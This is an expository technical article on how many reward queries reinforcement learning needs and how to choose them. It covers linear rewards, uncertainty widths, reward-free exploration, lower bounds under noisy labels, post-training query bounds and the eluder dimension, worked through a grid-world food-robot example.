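# How many reward queries reinforcement learning needs, and how to choose them

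## Reinforcement learning when reward labels must be requested

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that takes actions, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Textbook treatments assume that the agent automatically receives a reward, a number measuring how good the latest step was, after every action, as in a video game with a running score. This assumption fails for tasks such as driving through a busy city or holding a conversation. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that people understand such tasks through concepts like safety and enjoyment, which are hard to turn into a formula. Someone then has to look at what the agent did and judge it, which takes time or money. The theory of reward queries studies how few of these judgments are enough for good behaviour, and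 which ones an agent should request.

### States, actions and return

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates an unknown reward with a robot that gathers food for a person on a small grid. The robot can make four moves, walls block some cells, and more food is always better. The robot does not know the person's tastes, but it can ask for ratings of the food.

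A state here is the robot's position together with the food still on the grid. An action is a move to a neighbouring cell, and the reward is the person's liking for whatever the robot picks up. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. One run from the start to the last move is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is a trajectory. The number of steps in an episode is the horizon H, which is 4 for this robot. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects in an episode on average, and an optimal policy is one with the highest return. (Some authors let the process run forever and shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) then does roughly the job of H.)

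Two routes are serious candidates, one past the cherry and the apple and the other past the cherry and the corn. Suppose the person values the cherry at 0.2, the apple at 0.76 and the corn at 1 (these numbers are invented). The first route has a return of 0.96 and the second a return of 1.2. Lindner and colleagues write the return as a scalar product, G(π) = ⟨f, r⟩, where f lists how often policy π visits each state and r lists the rewards of those states. The robot can estimate f by moving around, but it has to ask the person questions to estimate r.

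### Two separate costs

A reward query is one request for information about the reward, made to a person or another costly judge. An algorithm's query complexity is the number of reward queries it needs to reach a stated goal. Environment steps are counted separately.

Krueger and colleagues build this separation into the problem definition. At each step, their agent chooses an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward at a query cost c > 0. It receives the reward whether or not it observes it, and aims to maximize total reward minus total query cost. Observing transitions is free, so the agent can benefit from learning how the environment works before querying rewards. Their example is a clinical trial, where the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it requires expensive medical tests. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for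 Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, describe the same imbalance in drug discovery, where generative models propose candidate molecules in bulk but checking each one requires a simulation or an experiment.

Reinforcement learning can need far fewer reward queries than environment steps. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) cites an earlier system that learned complex tasks with about 100 to 1,000 queries and about a million environment steps. Whether the queries still cost more than the steps depends on the price of an answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. Simulated robots learned from 700 such answers and Atari-playing agents from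 5,500. For one Atari run, a day of computing cost about $25 and the labels, at the US minimum wage, about $36. Since these costs were close, Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns.

Longer and harder behaviour takes people far more time to judge. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators read each run in full, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The final set of 1,019 runs took roughly 800 human hours, or about 47 minutes per run. A single annotator would take less time to produce a label below benchmark quality, but 47 minutes is hundreds of times as long as a 2017 clip comparison took. The paper also tested 27 vision-language models as judges. The few accurate enough to trust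 were too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training requires, and even the best judge was right less than 70% of the time on the hardest runs.

The form of the question also affects how long annotation takes. In a study with five annotators, *ARM* (2026), on robot manipulation, compared a simple three-way label (+1, 0 or −1) with marking the exact boundaries between subtasks. Annotators got through 250 samples in an eight-hour shift with the three-way label and 100 when marking boundaries. Counting queries also leaves out waiting time. If the agent asks in the middle of an episode, a person has to be on call, which Krueger and colleagues note is itself costly. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by gathering all trajectories first and sending the questions in one batch, so that many people can answer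 in parallel.

### Kinds of reward query

The smallest query is about a single state or action. The food robot asks for a number rating how good an apple is. Kong and Yang ask only whether an action in a given state is good or bad, and they allow for mistakes. In their model, the person answers "good" with probability above one half exactly when the action is good, so combining repeated or related answers can correct an error.

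Other questions concern a whole trajectory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), the agent receives one score per episode, the sum of its rewards, and has to work out which steps earned it. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) replaces this score with a single good-or-bad verdict, because a person can more easily say whether a self-driving car or a robot did well over a whole run than grade each moment of it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), the agent receives one label for each stretch of a trajectory, either a good-or-bad verdict or the sum of the rewards in that stretch.

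In a comparison query, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. Language models usually use this form because hardly anyone can rate each word of a text separately, but most people can say which of two texts they prefer (Wu and Sun, 2023, *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*). Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They also found that the reward model learned more per clip, but less per frame, from longer clips. Two algorithms with equal query complexity can therefore require quite different amounts of human work if one shows single frames and the other shows minutes of video.

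People can also give demonstrations, corrections of a flawed trajectory, and descriptions that attach a value to a whole group of similar situations (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*). But the theorems deal almost entirely with ratings, good-or-bad labels and comparisons. Many of these queries are what Lindner and colleagues call linear reward queries, whose answer is a weighted sum of the rewards of some states, plus noise. A state rating puts weight 1 on one state, and a trajectory score puts weight 1 on every state the trajectory visits. A comparison is also linear if its answer measures the difference in reward between two trajectories, with weights of +1 on the states of one and −1 on the states of the other.

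### Two goals, and the notation for counting

The number of queries needed depends on the goal. The first goal in this literature is to finish with an ε-optimal policy, one whose return is within ε of the best possible. In the food example, the apple route's return is 0.24 below the corn route's, so the apple route is ε-optimal for ε = 0.3 but not for ε = 0.1. Queries and trajectories are partly random, so no algorithm is certain to find an ε-optimal policy. Instead, the guarantee is that it finds one with probability at least 1−δ, for a small δ such as 0.05.

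The second goal is low regret, the total return lost during learning compared with always following an optimal policy. A robot that takes the apple route for ten episodes before switching to the corn has a regret of 2.4. Regret matters when actions taken during learning have consequences, such as when each episode involves a patient or customer. Wu and Sun try to keep both the regret and the number of queries low over T rounds. Krueger and colleagues combine the two by adding c to the regret for every query, which leaves one quantity to minimize but requires deciding how much reward a human answer is worth.

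Both goals have limitations. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) notes that an algorithm can meet the ε-optimal standard and still fall ε/2 short of the best in every episode forever, because the standard does not require further improvement. Regret is a sum, so it does not distinguish a few disastrous episodes from many slightly poor ones. In drug treatment, for example, it would not distinguish rare severe complications from common minor side effects.

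Results about either goal are stated in notation that describes growth. f = O(g) means that f is at most C times g, for some constant C that does not depend on quantities such as ε, H or the number of features. f = Ω(g) means that f is at least some positive constant times g. Lower bounds, which state that no algorithm can succeed with fewer queries, usually use Ω. Õ is like O but also omits factors that are powers of logarithms. These expressions don't give the actual number of labels needed, since an algorithm that needs 10/ε² queries and one that needs 10,000/ε² are both O(1/ε²). The logarithmic factors that Õ omits can also be large. For example, the square of the natural logarithm of a million is about 190. The notation is therefore useful for predicting how a budget grows as the task gets harder, but it is a poor guide to how large the budget should be initially.

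### Linear reward and the uncertainty width

If each state's reward could be anything, rating one state would reveal nothing about the others. Most of the theory therefore assumes some structure, most commonly a linear reward r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ, where φ(s,a) is a list of d known features of state s and action a, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. The agent then needs to learn d numbers, however many states there are. A linear reward can still represent the unstructured case by using one feature for every state-action pair, but then d equals the number of pairs.

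Each food has two features, sweetness and crunch. The cherry is (1, 0), the corn is (0, 1) and the apple is (0.8, 0.6). The values from the earlier example correspond to weights θ = (0.2, 1), so this person cares a little about sweetness and a lot about crunch.

The design matrix is a running record of which features the ratings have covered. It starts as λI, the identity matrix times a small positive number λ, and each rating of an item with features φ adds the outer product φφᵀ:

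Σ = λI + (sum of φφᵀ over all rated items).

The uncertainty width of an item is √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). If λ = 1 and the robot asks about the cherry n times, each rating adds 1 to the top left entry of Σ and changes nothing else. Σ is then diagonal with entries 1+n and 1, and its inverse has entries 1/(1+n) and 1. The cherry's width is 1/√(1+n), which falls towards zero as n grows, while the corn's width stays at 1. The apple's width lies between the two, at √(0.64/(1+n) + 0.36), and never falls below 0.6 because cherry ratings give no information about crunch.

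| Ratings so far | Width, cherry | Width, apple | Width, corn |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 cherry | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 99 cherry | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 3 cherry, 1 corn | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

After three cherry ratings, a single question about the corn does more to pin down the apple than 96 further questions about the cherry.

The width determines an error bar on the predicted reward. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) constructs a confidence set around the fitted weights θ̂, containing all θ with (θ−θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ−θ̂) ≤ β. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with many labels and long in the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward that any θ in the set predicts for φ differs from the fitted prediction by at most √β times the width. Zhang and colleagues use a bound of this type that holds for all states and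 actions at once with probability at least 1−δ. The multiplier grows with d and only very slowly with the number of labels.

The width depends on which items the person rated, not on the ratings themselves, so the agent can calculate how much a question would shrink it before asking. The width is a reliable guide to prediction error only if the features capture what the person cares about. If the person also cares about ripeness and no feature measures it, the widths keep shrinking while the predictions stay wrong.

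### From labels to a plan

For numerical ratings, Zhang and colleagues fit the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The solution is θ̂ = Σ⁻¹ times the sum of φ·(rating) over the rated items. For comparisons, the usual method is to choose the reward function that makes the observed preferences most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, which links the chance of preferring one trajectory over another to the difference in their total rewards. The agent then treats the fitted reward as the real one and plans with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhan and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps: collect trajectories, obtain answers, fit the reward, and compute a policy.

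This calculation can be done by hand for the food robot. Three cherry ratings of 0.2 give θ̂ = (0.15, 0), where the weight on crunch is zero only because the robot has no data on it. The predicted values are 0.12 for the apple and 0 for the corn, so the robot wrongly takes the apple route. One corn rating of 1 changes the weights to (0.15, 0.5) and the predictions to 0.42 for the apple and 0.5 for the corn, so the robot switches to the corn route, which is better. Its estimates are still far from the true values of 0.76 and 1, but they are in the right order, which is enough to choose correctly between these two routes.

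Errors in the fitted reward cause harm when planning steers the agent towards them. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method that collected all its labels at the start of training, before the agent had learned to play. In the game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

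## How many reward labels are unavoidable

An agent that computes its policy from a fitted reward can fall short of the best policy because it has a poor model of how the environment responds to actions or because the fitted reward is wrong. The agent needs labels only to correct the reward, since it can learn the environment by acting.

### How much each error costs

Write G(π, r) for the return of policy π under reward function r. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the fitted one, π* the optimal policy under r, and π̂ the policy that the agent computes from r̂. Suppose that planning is accurate to within ε_P, meaning that no policy beats π̂ by more than ε_P when r̂ is the reward. Suppose also that r̂ is within η of r at every state and action. Over H steps, replacing r by r̂ changes the return of any policy by at most Hη. The loss from following π̂ then splits into three differences:

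G(π*, r) − G(π̂, r) = [G(π*, r) − G(π*, r̂)] + [G(π*, r̂) − G(π̂, r̂)] + [G(π̂, r̂) − G(π̂, r)] ≤ Hη + ε_P + Hη.

The policy therefore loses at most ε_P + 2Hη, and only η depends on labels. To guarantee an ε-optimal policy, the agent can aim for ε_P = ε/2 and η = ε/(4H). For H = 4 and ε = 0.1, this means knowing every reward to within 0.00625.

This requirement is often much stricter than necessary. After its four ratings, the food robot still underestimated the corn by 0.5, so the formula allows a loss of 4 from the reward error alone, although the best route earns only 1.2. The robot chose the best route and lost nothing. Since return equals ⟨f, r⟩, a sharper version of the bound is ε_P + ⟨f* − f̂, r − r̂⟩, where f* and f̂ are the visit frequencies of π* and π̂. Reward errors cancel at states that both policies visit equally often, such as the cherry on both routes, and have no effect at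 states that neither policy visits.

### Exploring without rewards

In reward-free exploration, the agent collects data about the environment before it sees any reward. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, give an algorithm for an environment with S states and A actions:

1. The agent builds an exploration policy. It starts by acting at random and counts its visits N to each combination of state, action and time step. After each episode it assigns every combination an artificial reward of 1/(c + N), where c is a constant, so rarely visited combinations pay more. It then updates its policy to collect more of this reward. The exploration policy is the average of all the policies from this stage.
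2. The agent runs the exploration policy for many more episodes and stores every transition. The stored counts give an estimated probability for each next state.
3. When a reward function arrives, the agent plans from the stored data alone. It works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty from the value of each action. The penalty is larger where data are scarce, which steers the plan away from places the agent barely knows.

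Some combinations are so hard to reach that no policy visits them often. The algorithm does not try to learn these accurately, because mistakes there hardly change any policy's return.

The stored data can serve many reward functions, so Kong and Yang explore the environment only once for several tasks and ask people new questions for each task.

Ridel and Cohen prove that an agent whose exploration must prepare it for every possible reward function needs at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes. In their hard example, the agent can wait in the starting state before heading for one of many branches, and the transition probabilities in each branch change from one time step to the next. A reward function revealed later can make it optimal to leave at one particular moment for one particular branch, so the agent must have studied every branch at every time step. In reward-agnostic exploration,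 where the reward comes from a fixed class whose size is polynomial in S, A and H, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, apart from logarithmic factors and an extra term of order S²AH⁴/ε that matters when ε is not small.

*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removes the extra term when the agent knows all M possible reward functions in advance. Its algorithm needs about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes, again up to logarithmic factors. Its lower bound replaces log M with the smaller of log M and S. The number of episodes needed therefore grows logarithmically with M until M reaches about e^S, beyond which preparing for all possible rewards takes no more episodes.

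A linear reward with d features fits into this framework if d is well below S. A set of roughly (1/η)^d reward functions can include one within η of every linear reward of bounded size, and the logarithm of this number is d log(1/η). The agent can therefore prepare for all these rewards with about d times as many episodes as it needs for one, up to logarithms. However, the computation grows with M, because Chen and Zhang's algorithm computes a policy for each of the M functions in every learning episode. With d = 10 and η = 0.01, M is about 10²⁰.

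These are counts of episodes, not labels. With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 20 and ε = 0.2, the formula SAH³/ε² gives 80 million episodes and S²AH³/ε² gives 8 billion, ignoring constants. No person has to look at any of them. If the agent instead asked for a rating at every step, even the smaller figure would mean 1.6 billion ratings. But the agent still has to run the episodes, and running millions of them is realistic in a simulator but not in a clinical trial.

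Tables of visit counts don't work when there are too many states to visit. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the counts with a regression model and explore where its predictions are most uncertain. If a simulator lets the agent start from any state, the agent samples the most uncertain state and action each time. In their analysis, an agent that has to reach states through its own actions needs about H times as many samples, where H is the episode length.

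### Finding a hidden reward

Even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can need a huge number of labels if the reward of one state gives no information about the rewards of others.

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) reduce this problem to a guessing game. One of M items carries a reward, and the agent can ask about one item at a time and always gets a correct answer. To find the rewarded item with probability 0.9, wherever it is, any algorithm needs at least 0.9M questions in the worst case.

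The proof places the reward at an item chosen uniformly at random. Until the agent finds it, every answer is "no", so the agent could fix its whole list of questions in advance. If the list covers fewer than 0.9M items, the reward lies outside it with probability greater than 0.1. Choosing the list at random does not help, because its chance of containing the reward is an average over fixed lists, and some fixed list does at least as well as the average.

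An agent that stops as soon as it finds the reward needs fewer questions on average. *Learning with Good Feature Representations* (2019) proves that asking in random order takes (M+1)/2 questions on average and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For M = 1,000, this is about 500 questions, compared with 900 for a fixed budget that succeeds 90% of the time.

Du and colleagues turn the game into a reinforcement learning problem on a binary tree with H levels. The agent goes left or right at each step, and exactly one of the 2^(H−1) end points has a reward of 1. All other states have a reward of 0, so ratings along the way don't help the agent locate the reward. With 20 levels there are 524,288 end points, and the agent has to try about 472,000 of them to find the reward with probability 0.9. Knowing in advance where every move leads doesn't reduce this number.

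Structure in the reward can reduce the number of labels needed. If the reward is exactly linear in d known features, d error-free answers about items with linearly independent features determine all the weights. An approximately linear reward may not give this reduction. Du and colleagues show how to give M items nearly perpendicular features, so that a linear function predicts every reward to within an error b but the rewarded item is as hard to find as it would be without the features. This takes about 8 ln(M)/b² features, or 1,769 for a million items and b = 0.25. An exactly linear reward with that many features would need at most 1,769 error-free answers, whereas this approximately linear one needs 900,000. The construction requires b to be at least around √(H/d), so it doesn't cover features that fit the reward much more closely.

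The argument assumes that each query covers a single item. If a person could say whether the reward lies in a given half of the list, ten answers would be enough to find it among 1,000 items.

### Settling a question when answers are noisy

Kong and Yang measure the reliability of good-or-bad labels with a noise margin Δ. For every state and action, the probability of a "good" label differs from one half by more than Δ. A judge who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of about 0.3.

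The simplest remedy for wrong answers is to ask n times and take the majority. If the answers are independent and each is right with probability at least ½ + Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong majority to exp(−2nΔ²). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²).

For δ = 0.05, this is 17 answers when Δ = 0.3 and 600 when Δ = 0.05. A judge whose margin is six times smaller therefore requires about 36 times as many answers. Raising the confidence level increases the number much less. To settle 1,000 unrelated questions with at least a 95% chance of getting all of them right, the agent replaces δ with δ/1,000, which raises the 17 answers per question to 56.

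No cleverer way of combining the answers can avoid the factor 1/Δ². To see this, compare two hypotheses about an action. Under the first it is good, and each answer is "good" with probability ½ + Δ. Under the second it is bad, and the probability is ½ − Δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one answer provides, on average, for telling two hypotheses apart. Here it is

D = 2Δ ln((1+2Δ)/(1−2Δ)),

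or about 8Δ² when Δ is small. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard result in statistics, the error probabilities of any decision rule under the two hypotheses add up to at least ½ exp(−nD). If neither may exceed δ, then n must be at least ln(1/(4δ))/D.

This lower bound depends on Δ and δ in the same way as the majority-vote formula, but the constants differ. The exact minimum number of labels lies between the two and can be computed directly, because majority vote is the best rule for these two hypotheses.

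| Noise margin Δ | Lower bound | Exact minimum | Majority-vote formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 81 | about 270 | 600 |

*Answers needed for an error probability of at most 0.05, with the number of answers fixed in advance.*

Stopping early saves more queries. For Δ = 0.05, an agent that keeps asking until it has received one answer 15 more times than the other is wrong less than 5% of the time and needs about 136 answers on average.

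Noisy answers multiply the number of queries a search needs. In *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) study how to decide whether at least one of n items is good when each answer is wrong with a known probability p. As the allowed error probability δ approaches zero, the minimum expected number of queries approaches n ln(1/δ)/D, where D is the same divergence as above with p = ½ − Δ. For 1,000 items, 80% accuracy and δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 8,300 queries. Finding the largest of n numbers from noisy pairwise comparisons takes the same number of queries.

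All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. A person who hears the same question twice will probably repeat the first answer, so the 17 answers have to come from different people or from differently worded questions. Shared errors are a worse problem, because if most judges mistake a bad action for a good one, more votes only make the agent more confident in the mistake.

### Why precision costs 1/ε²

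When labels are only good or bad, an agent that knows which label is right knows the reward exactly. Kong and Yang can therefore prove a query bound that does not contain ε. Real-valued rewards differ because two of them can be arbitrarily close.

The problem appears even when H = 1, where the agent takes one action and receives one reward, which is called a bandit problem. Suppose the robot must choose between the apple (0.76) and the corn (1), and individual ratings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of n ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many ratings. To pick the corn with 95% probability, the robot needs about 24 ratings of each food. If the gap were 0.024 instead of 0.24, it would need about 2,350 of each.

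The two-hypothesis argument shows that better statistics cannot fix this. For normally distributed ratings with standard deviation σ, one rating provides evidence of g²/(2σ²) for telling apart two values that differ by g. An agent that must find an ε-optimal action has to distinguish gaps just above ε, so it needs on the order of σ²/ε² ratings. (If the agent also has to earn reward while it learns, *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that its regret keeps growing in proportion to time until it has made enough queries.)

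The number of labels needed can also grow with the number of features, d. In a linear bandit, where the reward is linear in the features, finding an ε-optimal action can require on the order of d²/ε² samples, according to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022). For intuition about the d², suppose each action consists of d yes-or-no choices that contribute equally to the reward. If getting a constant fraction of them wrong loses about ε, each choice is worth only about ε/d. Detecting an effect of that size in ratings with noise of standard deviation 1 takes about d²/ε² ratings. The agent can use the same ratings to study all d choices, so the total isn't multiplied by d again. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 10,000 ratings, ignoring constants. This example has 2^d actions, and a problem with only a few actions can need fewer ratings.

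The same paper extends its bound to reinforcement learning with linear features, where the bound holds even if the agent knows the reward function. In that setting, d²/ε² measures how much interaction the agent needs to learn the environment. The same expression can therefore count human labels in one theorem and interaction that needs no labels in another, so anyone who uses a published rate to plan a budget has to check which one it counts.

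A reward that is a smooth but nonlinear function of its inputs takes even more samples to learn precisely. Kayal and colleagues cite a lower bound of order (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) samples for bandits, where d is here the number of input dimensions and ν describes how smooth the function is. With d = 4 and ν = 2, the exponent is 4, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times for a linear reward.

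### Reward queries in language-model post-training

Language models first learn to predict text. Many then go through post-training, in which reinforcement learning rewards them for good responses. Writing a token (a word or part of a word) just adds it to the response, so the model doesn't need to explore to learn what its actions do. The possible responses form a tree like the one Du and colleagues used, with a branch for every possible next token. How much of this tree the model has to search depends on what it has already learned.

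Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a lower bound on the number of reward queries in a simplified version of this problem. It uses the following quantities:

- A response has N tokens, and each token is one of k possibilities, which makes k^N possible responses.
- Every prompt has exactly one correct response. A reward query submits a response to a prompt and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, without noise.
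- The base model is the model before post-training. The probability it gives to the correct response is called the likelihood of that prompt.
- The likelihood quantile Q(ε) is the largest number α such that at most a fraction ε of prompts have a likelihood of α or less. Setting aside the worst fraction ε of prompts, the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least Q(ε) on the rest.
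- The margin γ measures how clearly the features separate right from wrong. Some fixed linear scoring rule, with weights and features of length at most 1, gives the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token, provided all earlier tokens are correct. (This γ has nothing to do with discounting.)

To reach an expected error below ε on new prompts, a learner may need at least on the order of

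1/(γ² Q(ε))

reward queries, apart from logarithmic factors. More precisely, the quantile is taken at an error slightly above ε. The learner also needs on the order of 1/(γ²ε) prompts.

This is a worst-case result. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct a base model and a set of features for which every learner with access to the model fails on some task satisfying the margin condition unless it makes this many queries. The base model gives the correct response a likelihood of α on most prompts, but on a small fraction ε* it does no better than random guessing, which gives a likelihood of k^(−N). The proof also needs γ < 1/N and at least k/γ² features.

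The count is the number of unrelated prompts times the number of candidate responses per prompt. The features allow roughly 1/γ² prompts for which the answer to one doesn't help with the others. For each prompt, the base model narrows the correct response down to 1/α candidates but gives them all the same probability. The learner then has to guess on each prompt, and after l guesses among m candidates it still fails with probability at least (m−l)/m.

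Suppose γ = 0.01, k = 10 and N = 50, and the base model gives the correct response a 1% likelihood on 99% of prompts and guesses at random on the remaining 1%. An error of 2% is possible without solving any of the hard prompts, so the bound is on the order of 100/γ², or a million queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. An error of 0.5% requires solving some of the hard prompts, which replaces the 100 with 10⁵⁰. Real tasks can require fewer queries because many prompts have more than one acceptable response, and each additional one raises the chance that the model samples a response that earns a reward.

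The bound is close to the best possible, because Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also give an algorithm that needs about (1/Q(ε) + 1/ε)/γ² queries. The algorithm first tries a response from the current model. If this is wrong, it draws more responses, on average half from the base model and half at random, until one is correct or it reaches a limit. If it finds a correct response, it trains on it.

They looked for the same barrier in a real model by comparing Qwen3-8B, which is post-trained, with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the likelihood of a correct answer on many problems, but on the hardest ones the estimated likelihood was zero for both models. Each estimate comes from 64 attempts, and a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 64 more than half the time. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish problems the models cannot solve from problems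 they rarely solve.

If a judge can check a partial response after each token, the number of queries no longer grows exponentially with response length, because the learner can settle the first token before moving on to the second. Even when the base model is no better than random guessing, the number of queries falls from about (k^N + 1/ε)/γ² to about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ². For k = 10 and N = 50, Nk is 500. In a synthetic task with 128-token responses, the base model began with a likelihood below 10⁻¹² on 4 of 32 groups of prompts. Training that rewarded only complete responses did not improve any of these four groups after about 4.1 million responses, while training with rewards after each token raised their average likelihood.

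## Exploring first and then querying a few states

If a reward is exactly linear in d known features, d error-free answers can determine it. If answers are noisy, settling a single yes-or-no question takes on the order of 1/Δ² of them, where Δ is the noise margin. Kong and Yang deal with both problems at once. Their agent explores the environment without rewards and then asks a person to label selected states and actions as good or bad. It needs

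Õ(H·dim²/Δ²)

labels, where H is the horizon and dim measures how complex the person's pattern of answers can be. The accuracy ε of the final policy does not appear in this expression. The agent can come as close as it likes to the best policy by exploring longer, without asking more questions.

### What the theorem assumes

The reward is binary. At each time step, every state-action pair z is worth either 0 or 1, as when a robot practises a backflip and a person judges whether it succeeded. When the agent asks about z, the person answers "good" with probability f\*(z), and the true reward is 1 exactly when f\*(z) is above one half. The theorem also requires the following:

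- The agent knows a class F of functions that contains f\*. In the linear model, f(z) = (1 + ⟨φ(z), w⟩)/2 for known features φ and unknown weights w. In the logistic model, f(z) is a logistic function of ⟨φ(z), w⟩.
- The person's answers have a noise margin of Δ. Statisticians call this condition Massart noise.
- Each answer is an independent random draw, even if the agent asks about the same z again.
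- The environment is either small enough for a table of visit counts or a linear MDP with non-negative features. In a linear MDP, the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action. If the features and weights are non-negative, each transition is equivalent to a passage through one of a few hidden categories. The current state and action determine the probability of each category, and the category determines the probability of each next state.

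The margin condition is strict because it covers every pair, including pairs no sensible policy visits. A person who is right 95% of the time almost everywhere but undecided about one odd situation has a margin near zero.

### The algorithm

1. The agent runs K episodes of reward-free exploration. The state-action pairs that it meets at time step h form the pool for that step. In the linear case, the agent replaces the action in each pair with a random one, so that the pool also covers actions it rarely took.
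2. The agent draws up a list of N questions. To pick the next one, it considers all pairs of functions in F that nearly agree on the items already listed, meaning that their squared differences there add up to at most β². The disagreement of a pool item is the largest gap between two such functions at that item. The agent adds the item with the largest disagreement to the list and repeats. The same item can enter the list several times.
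3. The person answers all N questions in one batch.
4. The agent fits a function to the answers by least squares and replaces it with a nearby function from a finite list. It sets the reward to 1 where this function is above one half and to 0 elsewhere.
5. After doing this for every time step, the agent plans with the estimated rewards and the transitions it recorded while exploring.

Like the uncertainty width, the disagreement depends only on which items are on the list, so the agent can draw up the whole list in advance. For a linear model, the two are proportional if limits on the size of the weights have no effect. In the earlier food example, all three widths start out equal, so the rule could pick any of the foods first. If it picks the cherry, the corn comes next, because its width is still 1.00 while the apple's has dropped to 0.82. After these two questions, all three foods have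 a width of 0.71.

The rule does not depend on whether an item matters for choosing a policy. If the pool also contained a bitter food in a far corner of the grid, and bitterness were a third feature, the food's width would stay at 1.00 until the robot asked about it. So the robot would ask about it early, even if no good route went near that corner.

### Eluder dimension

The bound uses the eluder dimension, a complexity measure from *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013). The name refers to an imagined "eluder" who chooses which items the learner sees and tries to present poorly understood ones for as long as possible. An item is ε-dependent on a list if any two functions in F whose squared differences on the list add up to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at that item. Otherwise it is ε-independent. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest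 sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every item is ε′-independent of the ones before it.

Suppose two possible sets of weights for the foods differ by a in sweetness and by b in crunch. Their predictions then differ by a for the cherry, b for the corn and 0.8a + 0.6b for the apple. If a² + b² is at most ε², the difference for the apple is at most ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the apple depends on the cherry and the corn together. It doesn't depend on the cherry alone, because when a = 0 and b = 1, the predictions agree for the cherry but differ by 0.6 for the apple.

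A sequence can be longer than the number of features if some items have weaker features than others. Suppose there is a single feature x between 0 and 1, with an unknown weight between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.01. The eluder starts with a very weak item, x just above 0.005, where two functions can differ by only slightly more than ε. Each later item can surprise the learner if its x² exceeds the sum of all the earlier squares. From the third item on, x² must therefore roughly double each time, and the sequence ends after 17 items.

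With d features, the length grows in proportion to d log(1/ε). Russo and Van Roy prove the upper bound, and *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound of the same order. Kong and Yang divide the length by log(1/ε) and let ε go to zero, which leaves a number of order d. In the one-feature example this number is 2/ln 2, about 2.9, so "dim = d" holds only up to a constant factor.

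Their dim is the larger of this number and the Kolmogorov dimension, which describes how quickly the number of functions needed to approximate all of F grows as the approximation gets finer. For linear models this is also of order d. Other classes behave very differently:

| Class of functions | ε-eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| Linear in d features | about d log(1/ε) |
| Exactly one of n items is good | about n |
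| Parity of an unknown subset of d yes-or-no features | at most d |
| One rectified linear unit with d inputs and weights of size up to R | at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) |

The second row is the guessing game from the lower bounds, where each "no" eliminates only one item. The parity class with 20 yes-or-no features has dimension at most 20, although writing it as a linear model would take more than 1,000 features. The last row covers rectified linear units, which neural networks are often built from. Each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a single unit with 10 inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the dimension is at least 9.8 million. It grows so quickly as ε shrinks that Kong and Yang's dim is infinite, so their theorem gives no guarantee for these units.

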